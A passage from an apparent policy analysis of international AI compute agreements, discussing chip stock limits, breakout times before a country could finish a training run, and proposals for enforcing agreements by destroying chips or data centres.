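*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, and the discussion below it identify another difference from nuclear deterrence. Both sides know that radar can detect missiles in the air, whereas the evidence for a dangerous AI project might be the opinion of experts who often disagree. A government might also destroy the chips for an unrelated reason, such as its rival's economy depending on them more than its own does. The critic adds that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before a government resorts to destroying chips, which could make countries unwilling to sign. Kokotajlo replies that the AI Futures Project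 would welcome a better procedure, but that transparency and the power to destroy chips would improve on the present situation even without one.

Davidson suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres when they detected a violation. This would remove the political delay. But with no human to confirm the finding, a false alarm could destroy much of two economies, and governments would have to trust the systems completely before agreeing to this.

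### Time that does not depend on a response

A low stock limit gives a long breakout time even if nobody destroys chips after the breach. B has only ten thousand chips on the day it leaves, so its run takes four years, even if the other parties spend the first year arguing. They still have to stop B before the run finishes and keep new chips from reaching it in the meantime.

The other parties may also find it easier to act. If another country destroyed B's ten thousand chips and B retaliated in kind, each would lose a few data centres, whereas under Plan A each could lose most of its industry. The threat to act is easier to believe when carrying it out would bring so much less harm on the country making it.

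The difficult decision comes at the beginning instead, when the parties give up chips they already own. A ban on new data centres would avoid that decision because it would leave existing chips in place. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version of Plan A with such a ban that let algorithms improve, and he notes that a country leaving it would need a long time to build more compute. But the United States already has about 36 million H100-equivalents, enough for a breakout in weeks, so only removing nearly all of them would give the other parties years to respond.
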